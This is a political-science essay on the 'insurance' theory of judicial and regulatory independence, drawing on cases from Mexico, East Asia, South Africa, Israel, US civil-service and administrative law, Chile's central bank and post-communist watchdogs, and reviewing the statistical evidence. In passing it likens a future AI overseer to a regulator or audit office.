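The opposition parties' behaviour is also ambiguous. The PAN bargained for a stronger court, as a party unsure of winning in 2000 would, but if it had been confident of winning, it should have wanted a weak one. The PRD, an even weaker party, voted against the reform. Finkel argues that it wanted a more powerful court and thought a limited reform would help keep the PRI in office, while Inclán Oseguera thinks it was opposing whatever the PRI proposed.

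Mexico's court thus clearly protected the PRI after it lost power, but it is uncertain whether the party sought that protection. Inclán Oseguera's strongest explanation for the court's new powers and Finkel's both start from the PRI's losses in the states, and both would give Zedillo a reason to want a court that could settle disputes between governments. At the state level, *Political Competition and Judicial Integrity* finds that competition alone is a poor predictor of which Mexican states adopted reforms to shield their courts from politicians.

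### Passing a reform and carrying it out

Finkel later wrote a book comparing Mexico with Argentina and Peru. According to the LMU Newsroom's summary, outside pressure or bargaining can get a ruling party to change the constitution, but the party often fails to pass the laws needed to carry out the change. It has a strong reason to pass them only when it thinks it will probably lose power.

In both Argentina and Peru, the president wanted a constitutional amendment that would let him run again. He could offer judicial reform in return, which also pleased the international lenders calling for it. Neither president had shown much respect for judges. Alberto Fujimori had purged Peru's Supreme Court in 1992, and Carlos Menem had enlarged Argentina's in 1990 and filled the new seats. Promising independent courts did little to constrain them as long as they did not have to keep the promise. Argentina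 amended its constitution in 1994, but Menem's government carried out the judicial changes only in the late 1990s, when it was losing power.

Mexico doesn't follow this pattern. Zedillo wasn't seeking re-election, the World Bank wasn't lending Mexico money for judicial reform, and the changes took effect within two months of his proposal. Finkel's distinction between passing a reform and implementing it still matters for any test of the theory, because the court constrains an incumbent only once it begins work. A government that signs a reform and then delays it may not have secured any protection for when it loses power.

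### South Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia

In Mexico, one party was losing its dominance. *Constitutional Courts in New Democracies* (Ginsburg, 2002) compares Asian countries where one party dominated when the constitution was written with one where several groups were about equally strong. It argues that this balance of power shaped each court's design.

| | South Korea, 1987 | Taiwan, 1947 | Mongolia, 1992 |
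|---|---|---|---|
| Who held power | Three factions with roughly equal support | The Kuomintang (KMT), led by Chiang Kai-shek | The former communist party (MPRP) |
| Who chose the judges | President, legislature and Supreme Court, three each | President, with another branch's approval | President, legislature and Supreme Court, three each |
| Could citizens petition the court? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Were its rulings final? | Yes | Yes | No, parliament could reject a first ruling |

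#### South Korea

Mass protests in 1986 and 1987 forced South Korea's military rulers to accept a directly elected president. Three factions then negotiated a constitution behind closed doors, and each had reason to think it might lose the first election. They gave up the ability to govern without judicial interference, which earlier rulers had guarded closely. In the 1970s, President Park Chung-hee had dismissed the judges who voted against him. The factions created a constitutional court with appointments divided three ways, so no single branch could fill it. Citizens could petition the court, so a losing faction could reach the judges without the government's permission.

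The court struck down a law in its first case and regularly struck down others afterward, though few observers had expected it to matter. It also narrowed the National Security Act, which the military governments had used against dissidents.

South Korea's Constitutional Court gave less help to people who had just lost power. In the mid-1990s, a new law allowed prosecutors to charge two former military presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, after the normal time limit had passed. The court let the prosecutions over the 1980 massacre of protesters at Kwangju go ahead. Both men were convicted, then pardoned in 1997. The Grand National Party lost the presidency that year but still controlled the legislature. When the new president avoided a confirmation vote by naming an "acting" prime minister, the party's legislators sued, but the court ruled that individual legislators had no right to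 bring the case.

Korea is good evidence that evenly matched factions will create a strong court, but weaker evidence that the court will protect the losing faction, since an independent court may rule against that faction or find that the dispute is not for it to decide.

#### Taiwan

Chiang Kai-shek expected to become and remain president, so he had no reason to share control over the appointment of judges, and he gave up very little of it. When Taiwan's constitutional court, the Council of Grand Justices, tried to restrain the government in the 1950s, the legislature cut its jurisdiction. The Council later helped Chiang's party, the KMT, by suspending elections to the National Assembly, which let members elected in mainland China in the 1940s keep their seats for decades.

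In 1990 the Council ordered those members to retire and called for new elections. Ginsburg thinks the Council was siding with one KMT faction against another rather than turning on the ruling party. President Lee Teng-hui wanted democratic reforms that the old members were blocking. New justices appointed in 1994 went further, for instance by ending a ban on rallies in favour of independence or communism.

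The KMT lost the presidency in 2000, and the Council soon stopped the new government from halting construction of a nuclear power plant the KMT had backed. So the party got some protection from the Council after its defeat. But the Council had gradually become active while the KMT was still in office, and a 1947 constitution written for a dominant leader can't explain that change.

#### Mongolia

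Mongolia's former communists accepted multi-party elections after demonstrations in 1989 and 1990, but they were still the strongest party when the country adopted its 1992 constitution. They accepted a court but limited its powers. If parliament rejected a ruling, the court had to rehear the case with all its judges and could make its decision final only by a two-thirds vote. A party that expected to control parliament would find this useful. Ginsburg (2009), in *Rule by Law or Rule of Law?*, concludes that the dominant parties in Mongolia and Taiwan kept substantial influence over their countries' courts after the transition to democracy.

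After the MPRP lost the 1996 election, the court ruled that members of parliament could not serve as ministers, which prevented the winning coalition from forming a cabinet out of its own members. Parliament passed a law and constitutional amendments to get around the ruling, but the court rejected them and backed down only in 2001. Ginsburg treats the affair as poor judgment that wasted the court's authority. But by obstructing the MPRP's successor, the court did what insurance is supposed to do for a party that has just lost. Mongolia's experience suggests that a court that does this can lose the standing it needs to protect anyone later.

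#### How far the comparison goes

Ginsburg says that parties choose three-way appointments when they are unsure who will win, but the table shows that Mongolia adopted the same arrangement as South Korea while one party dominated. Three-way appointment also gives a loser little protection if one party comes to control all three branches. The Mongolian parliament's power to reject the court's rulings fits his theory better.

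Events after the drafting may matter more. Ginsburg points out that South Korea and Taiwan, whose courts were the most active, both had periods in the 1990s when rival parties controlled the presidency and the legislature. Divided government gives judges more disputes to settle and makes it harder for politicians to punish them. Taiwan's court became strong under these conditions, although its designers never intended it to.

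Thailand, which Ginsburg also studies, shows that a country can create a powerful court without politicians who want insurance. Academics led the drafting of its 1997 constitution after wide public consultation, and they wanted a court to restrain politicians they considered corrupt.

### Japan as the contrast

Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) was confident of staying in office, so it had little reason to leave judges alone. It inherited the court from the constitution Japan adopted under American occupation in the 1940s, before the LDP existed. Japan's case can therefore help show when a ruling party tolerates independent judges, but not when one creates a court.

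Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) chose the justices of the Supreme Court it inherited and gave up little power to it. According to Ginsburg, the court had found legislation unconstitutional only about half a dozen times by 2002. He attributes this restraint to the LDP's long rule, relying on Ramseyer and Rasmusen's finding that judges who ruled against the government got worse posts.

John Haley objects that Japan's politicians left the courts alone. Even if he is right, unconventional judges could still have worse careers, because the senior judges who run the office that assigns posts might punish colleagues whose rulings they consider reckless, without any pressure from the LDP. The finding is therefore consistent with both his account and one in which politicians interfered.

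If Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) was disciplining judges, it should have relaxed its control as defeat became likely in the early 1990s, whereas the party's prospects should have made little difference if the judges were disciplining one another. This is a weak test, however, because the LDP returned to government within a year of its 1993 defeat, so its leaders may never have expected to be out of power for long.

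### Elites that don't expect to return

Some groups strengthen courts because they expect to lose power permanently. The political scientist Ran Hirschl describes threatened elites who move decisions from legislatures to courts while they still can, because they expect judges to share more of their values than future voters will. He calls this "hegemonic preservation". Saavedra Herrera treats the term as Hirschl's name for what Ginsburg calls insurance, but the two strategies can work quite differently.

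South Africa is the clearest example. The National Party had governed since 1948, elected mostly by white voters, and had long resisted a bill of rights. By the early 1990s it knew that elections open to everyone would leave it in a permanent minority. It gave up very little by agreeing to a constitutional court that could overrule parliament, since it would soon lose control of parliament anyway. Negotiators settled how judges would be appointed, but the next president, Nelson Mandela, would appoint them, partly from a judicial commission's list.

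The negotiators had also agreed on 34 principles that the permanent constitution would have to comply with. In 1996 the new court refused to approve the first version because parts of it broke those principles. The elected assembly had to revise it, even though the assembly's majority was far stronger than the National Party.

In Israel, the threatened elite Hirschl describes was largely secular and of European descent. Its hold on parliament weakened as religious parties and voters of Middle Eastern and North African descent gained influence. In 1992 parliament passed two Basic Laws protecting certain rights, and in 1995 the Supreme Court held that it could strike down statutes that violated them. Judges and lawyers held five of the nine seats on the committee that chose new judges, so a new parliamentary majority could not quickly remake the court.

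It is hard to say who in Israel wanted stronger courts as insurance against losing power. The group that Hirschl describes was spread across several parties, and the right-wing Likud led the government when the laws passed. The law on human dignity passed by 32 votes to 21 in a parliament of 120, and many who voted for it may not have realised how much power judges would draw from it. The motive of a social class is also much harder to check than that of a president who sent a bill to Congress.

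A declining elite can't offer its rival the mutual restraint that parties that alternate in power can offer each other. The new majority will face the court's limits for as long as it governs and may never need the court's protection. Like the party in the earlier example that wins nine elections in ten, it has no reason of its own to respect the court.

A declining elite must therefore rely on entrenchment or on its ability to cause trouble. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) argues that a new democracy lasts only if every group able to wreck it is better off keeping the bargain. This is why many successful transitions gave the old elite some protection against the majority, such as extra seats in the legislature or an upper house with a veto. The paper estimates the half-life of a democratic constitution at sixteen years.

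This kind of protection is likely to weaken as the old elite loses its power to disrupt. The PRI, the KMT and the MPRP all lost national power and later won it back, so their rivals had reason to worry about how they would use it. By contrast, the National Party's successor voted to disband in 2005.

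## Has fear of defeat also produced independent regulators and watchdogs?

An AI overseer would probably resemble a regulator or audit office more than a constitutional court, with staff who write rules, inspect companies and report their findings. Governments have more ways to control such bodies than courts, because ministers often hire the staff, set the budget and can read the files. A party that expects to lose office should worry about a rival inheriting that control, so the insurance theory ought to apply to regulators and watchdogs too.

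### Government jobs in the United States

For much of the nineteenth century, the party that won an American election gave government jobs to its supporters, who in return worked on its campaigns and gave it part of their salaries. A party that lost the presidency could no longer count on those jobs or the money. The Pendleton Act began to change this. According to the National Archives, it introduced competitive exams for federal jobs, banned anyone from demanding political service or contributions from employees, and created a Civil Service Commission to enforce the rules. President Chester Arthur, a Republican, signed it on 16 January 1883.

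The timing fits the insurance theory. Two months earlier, the Republicans had lost their House majority in a heavy defeat, and the 1884 election might put a Democrat in the White House for the first time since 1861. The Senate passed the bill by 38 to 5, and the outgoing House then passed it by 155 to 47, with only seven Republicans against. Nearly all the opposition came from Democrats, who stood to gain the jobs if they won, although most Democrats also voted for the bill. Their candidate, Grover Cleveland, won in 1884.

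The obvious rival explanation is public anger. In July 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield, who died that September. Bunk's *How Civil Service Protections Emerged After James Garfield’s Assassination* reports that new reform groups formed from Massachusetts to California within weeks. Reformers already had a plan. Partnership for Public Service's *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service* recounts that a congressman introduced the first civil service bill in 1865, and that Congress set up an advisory commission in 1871 but stopped funding it in 1875.

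Anger over Garfield's murder explains why reform was popular, but Congress didn't act until sixteen months after his death, within ten weeks of the midterm elections. That timing doesn't show that Republicans wanted insurance against losing power, because the elections may also have convinced them that voters wanted reform. A party can accept limits to avoid defeat without planning for what happens after it. Arthur had made his career through patronage, but he backed reform because he thought he needed reformers' votes to win re-election, according to *Civil Service Acts (1883)*. Business groups also wanted better postal and customs services. Manhattan Institute's *Radical Civil Service Reform Is Not Radical* cites a review of the votes which found that congressmen with a large post office or customhouse in their district were more likely to support the bill.

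The act also gave Republicans little protection at first. It covered about a tenth of the federal workforce (some 14,000 jobs, according to a Macmillan history textbook), so Cleveland could still give most jobs to Democrats. The National Archives says the act banned firing covered employees for political reasons, but *Civil Service Acts (1883)* reports that it did not protect employees from removal at first. Even without such a ban, a new government would gain less by firing a clerk if it had to choose the replacement by examination.

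But presidents could extend the act to more jobs by order. Cleveland did so after losing in 1888, and his successor, Benjamin Harrison, did so after losing to him in 1892. Each added thousands of postal jobs that his own party had been filling, shortly before the other party could fill them. These late extensions look more like insurance than the original act does, though a lame duck gives up very little by making them. By 1919 the act covered more than 70% of federal jobs.

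The states offer a better test because the same news about Garfield reached all of them, but only nine adopted civil service systems in the next fifty years. In *Elections and Reform*, Ting, Snyder and colleagues (2013) model a party that can use government jobs to help win elections. The party keeps patronage while it expects to win and protects the civil service when it expects to lose. In their data from states and cities, competition between the parties increased before reform. That fits the model, but closer elections also give a party more reason to court reform-minded voters.

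### The Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 still sets the basic rules for how US federal agencies make regulations and decide cases. Its history is more useful than the Pendleton Act's because the same group of politicians first opposed such rules and then accepted them.

From 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt and a Democratic Congress created agencies to regulate business as part of the New Deal, their response to the Great Depression. They gave these agencies wide discretion and often restricted the courts' power to review agency decisions. In *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, writing jointly as McNollgast, argue that New Deal Democrats had no reason to limit the agencies' discretion or allow more court review. Roosevelt's appointees were making the decisions these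 Democrats wanted, while hostile judges had issued over 1,600 injunctions against New Deal laws in his first two years.

Opponents of the New Deal tried to restrain federal agencies with the Walter–Logan bill of 1940. It would have given courts much more power over agency rules and forced agencies to reconsider recent rules if anyone substantially affected asked. It exempted nearly all the agencies that earlier Republican governments had created. The House passed it by 282 to 96, with Republicans voting 151 to 2 in favour and northern Democrats 71 to 45 against. The Senate passed it by only 27 to 25. Roosevelt vetoed it in December, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

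Six years later the APA passed the House without a recorded vote, and President Harry Truman signed it in June 1946. The law required agencies to publish their procedures and let people comment on proposed rules. Officials who investigated or prosecuted a case could not also decide it. People wronged by an agency could usually go to court. Judges could set aside arbitrary decisions and, where a law required a formal hearing, decisions that lacked substantial evidence.

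#### Protecting the New Deal from a Republican president

McNollgast attribute the Democrats' change of mind to the risk of losing power. Roosevelt had died in April 1945, Truman looked weak, and Republicans had a good chance of winning Congress in 1946 and the presidency in 1948. A Republican president could undo much of the New Deal without changing any law, by putting the New Deal's opponents in charge of the agencies.

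Suppose policy runs from 0, which New Deal Democrats want, to 10, which Republicans want, and an agency has enough discretion to move it by 4. Under a New Deal president, policy stays at 0. A Republican president could move it to 4, then veto any bill that would move it back. If new procedures cut the agency's discretion to 1, a Republican president could move policy only to 1. In exchange for this protection, the New Dealers accept that their own agencies also become slower and easier to challenge.

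Procedures limit an agency's discretion by making change slow and visible. An agency that wants to weaken a labour rule has to announce its plan, which gives unions time to object and to alert friendly members of Congress. It may then have to defend the new rule in court. By 1946 Roosevelt had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices and 184 lower-court judges, so New Dealers could expect a sympathetic hearing. In the earlier arithmetic, friendly judges lowered the premium and raised the share of the harm the act would prevent.

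This protection had a large gap, because Republicans could repeal New Deal laws outright if they won the presidency and both houses of Congress, whatever procedures the agencies followed. McNollgast argue that this partly explains why Republicans accepted the act, since it wouldn't prevent such a repeal. The gap also reduced what New Dealers could expect to gain from the act, because a party that wins the presidency often wins Congress too.

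But Truman won in 1948, and McNollgast think that no president hostile to the New Deal took office until Ronald Reagan, who was elected in 1980. Courts then blocked some of his appointees' attempts to roll back regulations, so the insurance did help, but more than thirty years later.

#### Why did the Republicans agree?

In *Comment on “The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act,” by McNollgast*, the law professor Alan Schwartz (1999) finds the Republicans' support for the act harder to explain than the Democrats'. In 1946 the Republicans were in much the same position as the Democrats ten years earlier, with a good chance of controlling the agencies but facing unfriendly courts. They should therefore have wanted weak courts and agencies with wide discretion. Schwartz argues that their best strategy was to wait until the 1948 election. If they won, they could use the agencies'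 discretion themselves, and if they lost, the Democrats would probably still agree to the act.

Waiting was riskier than he suggests. In 1948 the Republicans lost the presidential election and both houses of Congress. After winning all three, Democrats would have had much less reason to insure themselves against defeat, and might no longer have offered the deal. The APA also helped Republicans immediately by slowing new regulation and protecting businesses in disputes with agencies. A party with perhaps an even chance of winning could reasonably accept the deal.

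Schwartz also objects that Congress could have protected the New Deal more effectively by restraining particular agencies. It did restrain one in 1947, when the Taft–Hartley Act limited the National Labor Relations Board, the agency Republicans disliked most. He suspects that lawyers wanted general procedures because these would create legal work for them at every agency. The American Bar Association had drafted the first broad reform bill in 1933, and many New Deal lawyers who later left the agencies could expect to benefit too.

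Because nobody recorded the votes on the Administrative Procedure Act, McNollgast analyse the votes on the Walter–Logan bill and find that members' views on economic policy strongly predicted their support. This is good evidence that the 1940 fight over procedure was partly about the New Deal, but it doesn't test whether fear of losing the presidency changed Democrats' minds by 1946.

#### Insurance or an ordinary compromise?

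Eskridge and Ferejohn (2023) note that everyone agrees the act was a compromise. The legal historian George Shepherd calls it a "fierce compromise". It followed failed bills and shifting coalitions, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's summary of his account. Conservatives wanted stricter controls but offered no amendments because they feared the deal would collapse. A deal made as insurance against losing power would also be a compromise, so the question is why New Deal Democrats agreed to this one.

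New Deal Democrats may simply have had less power to refuse. By McNollgast's figures, northern Democrats, the core of New Deal support, fell from about 37% of the House in 1940 to about 29% in 1946. Upholding a veto takes just over a third of the votes in either house. Northern Democrats had enough House members to do this alone in 1940, but by 1946 they would have needed help from southern Democrats or the Senate. They might have accepted a mild bill because they feared a harsher one, even if they had never thought about what a Republican president would do with the agencies.

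The Second World War also explains some of the delay. Roosevelt's Attorney General had appointed a committee to study the agencies, and it reported in January 1941. Its members split seven to four, but Rabkin, in *The Origins of the APA*, says they disagreed about how much to do, and thinks the APA owed more to the minority's proposals. He argues that critics were seriously worried about the rule of law as dictatorships spread across Europe, so he rejects the idea that the debate was really about the New Deal. Congress then put the subject aside until late in the war. Members introduced no bills on it in 1942 or 1943 and seven in 1944 and 1945. If they were already returning to it while Roosevelt was alive, his death can't fully explain the timing.

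The APA also strengthened Congress against the president, which gave members of both parties a reason to support it. O'Neill, in *Constructing the Constitutional Legitimacy of the Administrative State*, groups it with two other laws of 1946, one of which reorganised Congress. Fear of a Republican president probably made New Deal Democrats more willing to accept the APA, but they had enough other reasons that they might have accepted a similar law anyway.

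### Chile's central bank

Chile's military ruler, General Augusto Pinochet, had a much clearer idea of when he would lose power. In October 1988 voters refused him another eight-year term, so the country would hold a competitive presidential election in December 1989. Two months before the election, his government passed a law making the central bank autonomous. The law removed the bank from the finance minister's influence and put a five-member board in charge, according to Country Studies' *The Central Bank and Monetary Policy*. The centre-left opposition coalition, the Concertación, won the election and took office in March 1990.

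Pinochet's supporters worried that an elected government would spend freely and make the central bank print money to pay for it. Boylan (1998), in *Holding Democracy Hostage*, argues that authoritarian elites create an autonomous central bank to constrain their successor when they know they are about to lose power and fear that a populist will replace them.

Some economists favored autonomy for a more public-spirited reason. They blamed Chile's long history of inflation on politicians' control of the central bank. That could justify autonomy, but it doesn't explain why the government waited so long. Pinochet's 1980 constitution called for an autonomous central bank, yet he governed for nine more years without passing the law to create one. He gave up control of monetary policy only when it was about to pass to someone else.

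The new law gave the five board members ten-year terms, with one seat becoming vacant every two years, so a president serving four years could replace only two of them. Each replacement also needed approval from the Senate, where senators appointed by the old regime gave the right a majority. If Pinochet had chosen all five members of the first board, the new government would have faced a hostile board throughout its term and had strong reason to attack it.

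Instead, the two sides shared the seats. The outgoing government and the Concertación each got two members they trusted, and they agreed on an independent economist, Andrés Bianchi, to lead the bank. Pinochet's side gave up a majority on the board in return for a better chance that the bank would last. The Concertación gained a voice in monetary policy. It may also have gained credibility with investors since, as Boylan recalls in *Taxation and Transition*, there was much speculation in late 1989 about whether it would derail the economic policies it inherited.

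The bank kept its autonomy, and *Eighty Years of History of the Central Bank of Chile* credits the 1989 law with helping to bring inflation under control. But the law shielded only part of economic policy from the elected government, which still controlled taxes and spending and passed a tax reform in 1990.

Chile is strong evidence that rulers create independent bodies to restrain their successors. It is much weaker evidence that a ruler will accept restraint himself, because Pinochet was leaving the presidency within months and gave up almost no power of his own. Boylan applies the same argument to Mexico, which made its central bank autonomous in 1993. Mexico fits the argument less well because the ruling party kept the presidency for seven more years, but this also meant that the party gave up real power while still in office.

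### Audit offices and ombudsmen after communism

After 1989, the new parties of central and eastern Europe had few members and little money, and they were taking over states with few safeguards. Whoever governed could hand out jobs, contracts and state companies. In *Post-Communist Competition and State Development*, Grzymala-Busse (2004) asks why only some governing parties gave up much of this advantage.

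She recorded when seven countries set up six kinds of safeguard, including audit offices, civil service laws and ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints against the state. The European Union began pressing applicants to reform their administrations in 1997, so what they did before then was largely their own choice. Hungary had a civil service law by 1992 and Poland by 1996, while the Czech Republic did not pass one until 2002, under EU pressure.

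The usual measures of political competition didn't separate early reformers from late ones. In both Poland and Bulgaria, the longest-serving governing party held office for only 27% of the period, but Poland reformed early and Bulgaria late. Grzymala-Busse thinks a governing party is restrained by an opposition that could plausibly replace it and constantly exposes what it does wrong. She measured this by how many questions members of parliament asked, how many seats belonged to parties that no other party would form a coalition with, and how many votes went to parties that mixed former communists with former dissidents, which blurred voters' choice.

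| Country | Questions per member each year | Seats held by parties shut out of coalitions | Vote for mixed parties | Reforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 4.42 | 0% | 3.3% | Early |
| Poland | 3.78 | 3% | 7% | Early |
| Hungary | 2.30 | 1% | 6% | Early |
| Bulgaria | 1.54 | 0.2% | 23.9% | Late |
| Czech Republic | 0.97 | 21% | 8% | Late |
| Slovakia | 0.94 | 19% | 48.5% | Late |
| Latvia | 0.84 | 18% | 39.9% | Late |

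In the Czech Republic, a governing party that felt safe from defeat did little to create independent oversight. No other party would govern with the two larger opposition parties, and the Social Democrats, the only realistic rival to Prime Minister Václav Klaus's Civic Democratic Party, held 8% of the seats until 1996. In 1993 the government put the audit office under its own control, and the office could not choose whom to audit. Klaus dismissed oversight bodies as hampering the market. The country had no securities regulator until 1998, after its stock market had become known for opaque dealings.

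Governments that feared losing created new watchdogs and even let the opposition lead some of them, according to *Developing the Formal Institutions of the State* (Grzymala-Busse, 2007). This let a rival examine their accounts while they were still in office, but they could reasonably hope to lead those watchdogs themselves after losing.

Her account contains two mechanisms, which we can't distinguish using the table. The first is insurance, where a government may create an audit office because it doesn't want its successor to plunder the state. The second is opposition scrutiny, where a government may behave better because a vocal opposition will tell voters if it doesn't. This scrutiny would restrain even a government that had never considered what would happen after it lost power.

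The evidence also comes from only seven countries. The figures are averages for 1990 to 2004, so they include many years after the early reformers had acted. Good audit reports may have given members of parliament more to ask about, in which case the watchdogs partly caused the lively opposition. Poland created its ombudsman in 1987, when the communists still ruled, so electoral competition can't explain that reform. Still, the difference between the groups is large, and the pre-1997 dates rule out EU pressure as the main explanation for the early reforms.

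### Freedom-of-information laws

A freedom-of-information law lets people request government documents. The governing party can already read them, so the law mostly helps journalists and rivals who want to embarrass it. After losing office, the party will need the law to find out what its successor is doing. *The political origins of transparency* (Berliner 2014) argues that uncertainty about who will govern next gives politicians a reason to want such laws. More than 80 countries had passed one by the time the paper was published.

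*Competing for transparency* tests this idea within Mexico by comparing how quickly its 31 states and Federal District passed their own transparency laws. More politically competitive states passed them sooner, even after allowing for the party in power, corruption and the strength of civil society. Comparing states is useful because, unlike countries, they share a constitution and the same main parties.

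States also hold elections at different times, which helps separate possible motives. A new governor keeping a campaign promise should pass a law soon after taking office, whereas one who wants insurance has more reason to act as a risky election approaches or after losing it. The study compared the dates of elections, inaugurations and new laws, and insurance explained the timing best. This timing is more direct evidence of motive than a link between competition and reform, although it can't show what any particular governor was thinking.

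In Mexico's states, political competition predicts information laws better than it predicts court reforms. This may be because governors have less to fear from a request for documents, which can embarrass them, than from an independent court, which can cancel their decisions.

### Rules that restrain whoever governs

The successful reforms applied to whoever held power. The Pendleton Act restricted Republican and Democratic patronage alike, and anyone could use Mexico's information law. The Walter–Logan bill, which mainly targeted New Deal agencies, failed, while the APA covered nearly every agency outside defence and passed without a recorded vote. This may partly answer Schwartz's question about why Congress chose general rules, since parties unsure who will hold power can agree on such rules more easily. Republicans got their restrictions on a single agency, the labour board, only after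 they had won Congress.

Most of these reforms also gave the losing side a way to monitor or challenge the government. Under the APA, a union or a company could read a proposed rule, object to it and go to court. Audit offices provided opposition parties with reliable figures, and information laws let them obtain documents. The Concertación's rivals had two seats on the central bank's board. The Pendleton Act is the exception, because it protected a party's appointees in their jobs but gave the party no new way to contest decisions.

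Fear of defeat is better supported as a reason for accepting watchdogs that inform the public than for accepting regulators that can block decisions. Incumbents give up little by granting rights to information, because an auditor or a journalist can expose a bad decision but usually can't stop it. Courts applying the APA and Chile's central bank had more power to stop a government from doing what it wanted, but insurance against losing office is only one of several plausible motives for the APA, and Pinochet had almost no time left to govern under the bank's new rules.

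## How strong is the statistical evidence, and what else could explain it?

Case histories can show that a government created a court or a watchdog when it was afraid of losing power, but not how often fear has that effect, because scholars tend to write about countries where something happened. Statistical comparisons also include countries where nothing did. They show fairly clearly that competitive politics and independent judges go together in established democracies. Whether a wish for insurance is the reason is less clear, and the pattern may reverse where democracy is weak.

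### Competition, punishment and independent judges

Researchers first looked for a link between independent courts and political competition alone. One such study, by Stephenson, found a link across 159 countries. But competition reflects only the chance of losing power, not how bad losing would be. In *The Demand for Insurance* (2025), Epperly and Zeng tried to measure both.

For severity, they looked at what had happened to each country's earlier leaders. They calculated the share of leaders since the Second World War who had suffered prison, exile or a violent death after leaving office. In 1970 this share was over 60% in Venezuela, 12.5% in Costa Rica and zero in India. They then combined it with competition:

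demand for insurance = competition × (1 + share of past leaders punished)

Competition is 0 when the opposition has no seats in the legislature, and it rises as the opposition gets larger and more united. Without the "1 +", demand would be zero in any country that had never punished a leader, however close its elections were. If competition is 0.38, demand is 0.38 in a country that has punished none of its past leaders and 0.57 in one that has punished half of them.

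Epperly and Zeng measured de facto judicial independence on a scale from 0 to 1 that draws on eight older measures. Their data covered over 2,200 country-years (each is one country in one year) from 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006. When demand rose within a country, its judges tended to be more independent the following year, even after allowing for income per person and the age of the democracy.

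The effect looks large. Demand was below 0.37 in a quarter of country-years and above 0.57 in another quarter. In the main estimate, a rise in demand from 0.37 to 0.57 is associated with a rise of one standard deviation in judicial independence (roughly how far a typical country-year is from the average). Epperly and Zeng compare this with how much the independence of Botswana's courts changed between the late 1970s and the mid-2000s.

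It is hard to tell how much of this comes from fear of punishment. In 57% of country-years, no past leader had been punished, so the measure of demand was the same as the measure of competition. But Epperly and Zeng find that combining competition with the severity of punishment predicts independence better than competition alone, which suggests that severity matters too.

The measure of competition is also ambiguous, because a large, united opposition both threatens the government at the next election and makes judges harder to punish now. Judges might therefore act more boldly even if nobody in government had thought about insurance.

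### Which way does the effect run?

Independent judges could also make politics more competitive, for instance by stopping a government from disqualifying its rivals. They could raise or lower the share of leaders who are punished, too. They might convict leaders who had broken the law, as South Korea's courts did with two former military presidents, or protect former leaders from invented charges. Epperly and Zeng count both fair and unfair punishments, since a nervous incumbent will notice both.

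To deal with this, Epperly and Zeng used *instruments*. An instrument affects the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Suppose a country strikes oil. Its government can now spend more without raising taxes, which should make it harder to beat. If the country's judges then become less independent, and oil has no other influence on judges, the government's safer position must be the reason. Foreign aid should work the same way. For severity, they used the share of past leaders punished in neighbouring countries, because a president who sees the leader next door go to prison may fear a similar fate. They multiplied oil production by one plus this share to make one instrument, and did the same with aid to make another.

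All of these could affect judges in other ways. A government with plenty of oil has less need to attract private investors, so it has less reason to offer them trustworthy courts. Aid donors often want judicial reform in return and sometimes pay for it. By one estimate, development institutions spent $700 million on judicial reform and the rule of law in the 1990s. Neighbouring countries often go through coups and democratic transitions at about the same time, which changes their courts as well as what happens to their leaders.

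Multiplying the parts together is also a problem, because oil and the punishment of neighbouring leaders both raise the instrument's value. Oil should reduce a government's fear of losing power, while punishment nearby should increase it. A country with a lot of oil and neighbours that punish fewer leaders can therefore get the same score as one with half the oil and neighbours that punish every leader, although the second government should be much more afraid.

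Epperly and Zeng report a standard check on whether the oil and aid instruments give compatible answers. A low p-value would count against the instruments, and the result was 0.08, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They treat this as evidence that the instruments are sound, but the margin is narrow, and the check can miss a flaw that both instruments share, such as the one in the neighbours' figures. In another test, the estimates with and without instruments differed by more than chance would explain. This matters because the one-standard-deviation figure comes from the estimate with instruments.

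The link between demand and independence is well supported, but its size is uncertain, and the instruments don't show convincingly that one causes the other.

### Do independent courts protect former leaders?

Independent courts work as insurance only if they protect leaders who have lost power. In *The Provision of Insurance?*, Epperly (2013) tested this with data on what happened to leaders after they left office between 1960 and 2004. Leaders were significantly more likely to escape punishment where courts were more independent. The pattern held in old and new democracies and at different levels of economic development.

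This supports what most writers on insurance had assumed, but it doesn't prove that independent judges protected former leaders. In some countries, politicians may be used to leaving defeated rivals unpunished. That restraint would keep former leaders out of prison and also stop governments from interfering with judges. Leaders who put up with independent judges may also have committed fewer crimes.

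If the protection does work, it could make later governments careless. After decades in which no former leader has gone to prison, a new president may conclude that defeat is harmless and the courts are a nuisance, without recognizing that the courts made defeat harmless. Under Epperly and Zeng's formula, such a country would likewise have a low demand for insurance.

### Rulers who don't face fair elections

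Dictators usually have more to fear from losing power than democratic leaders do, so we might expect them to want insurance most. Davis tested this on autocracies between 1960 and 2010. Nobody can survey dictators about how safe they feel, so she estimated their perceived risk from things they could observe: their age, civil unrest and economic crisis.

She first measured how well these factors predicted regime collapse. Each extra year of a leader's age was associated with about a 1.6% higher risk of collapse, and each step on a ten-point index of unrest with about an 11% higher risk. Economic crisis had no clear effect. She then used the resulting risk estimates to predict judicial independence in 2,212 country-years, on the same kind of 0 to 1 scale that Epperly and Zeng used.

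The coefficient was 0.015, with a margin of error from about 0.003 to 0.027. If a typical regime has a risk of 1, doubling that risk would raise predicted judicial independence by 0.015, or 1.5% of the scale. Unrest would have to rise by about seven steps out of ten to double the risk. Single-party rule was associated with a larger increase, 0.039. A court that was 0.015 more independent would give very little protection to a ruler who feared prison.

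The true effect could be larger, because the measure of fear is crude and crude measures tend to make effects look weaker than they are. It predicts the end of a regime rather than the fall of a leader, so it may miss the danger from a deputy who takes over and keeps the system running. An old dictator may also expect to die in office and have no use for a court. However, the 2,212 country-years provide much less evidence than 2,212 independent observations would, because a country's courts usually change little from one year to the next.

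A court may be the wrong protection for most dictators. Davis notes that autocrats usually lose power through coups or uprisings, and Epperly and Zeng call law "a weak shield against extra-legal attacks". Gibler, Randazzo and Reid, in *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, agree with earlier research that insurance does not adequately explain independent courts until a country democratises. Davis's result points the other way, but it is too small to cast much doubt on their conclusion.

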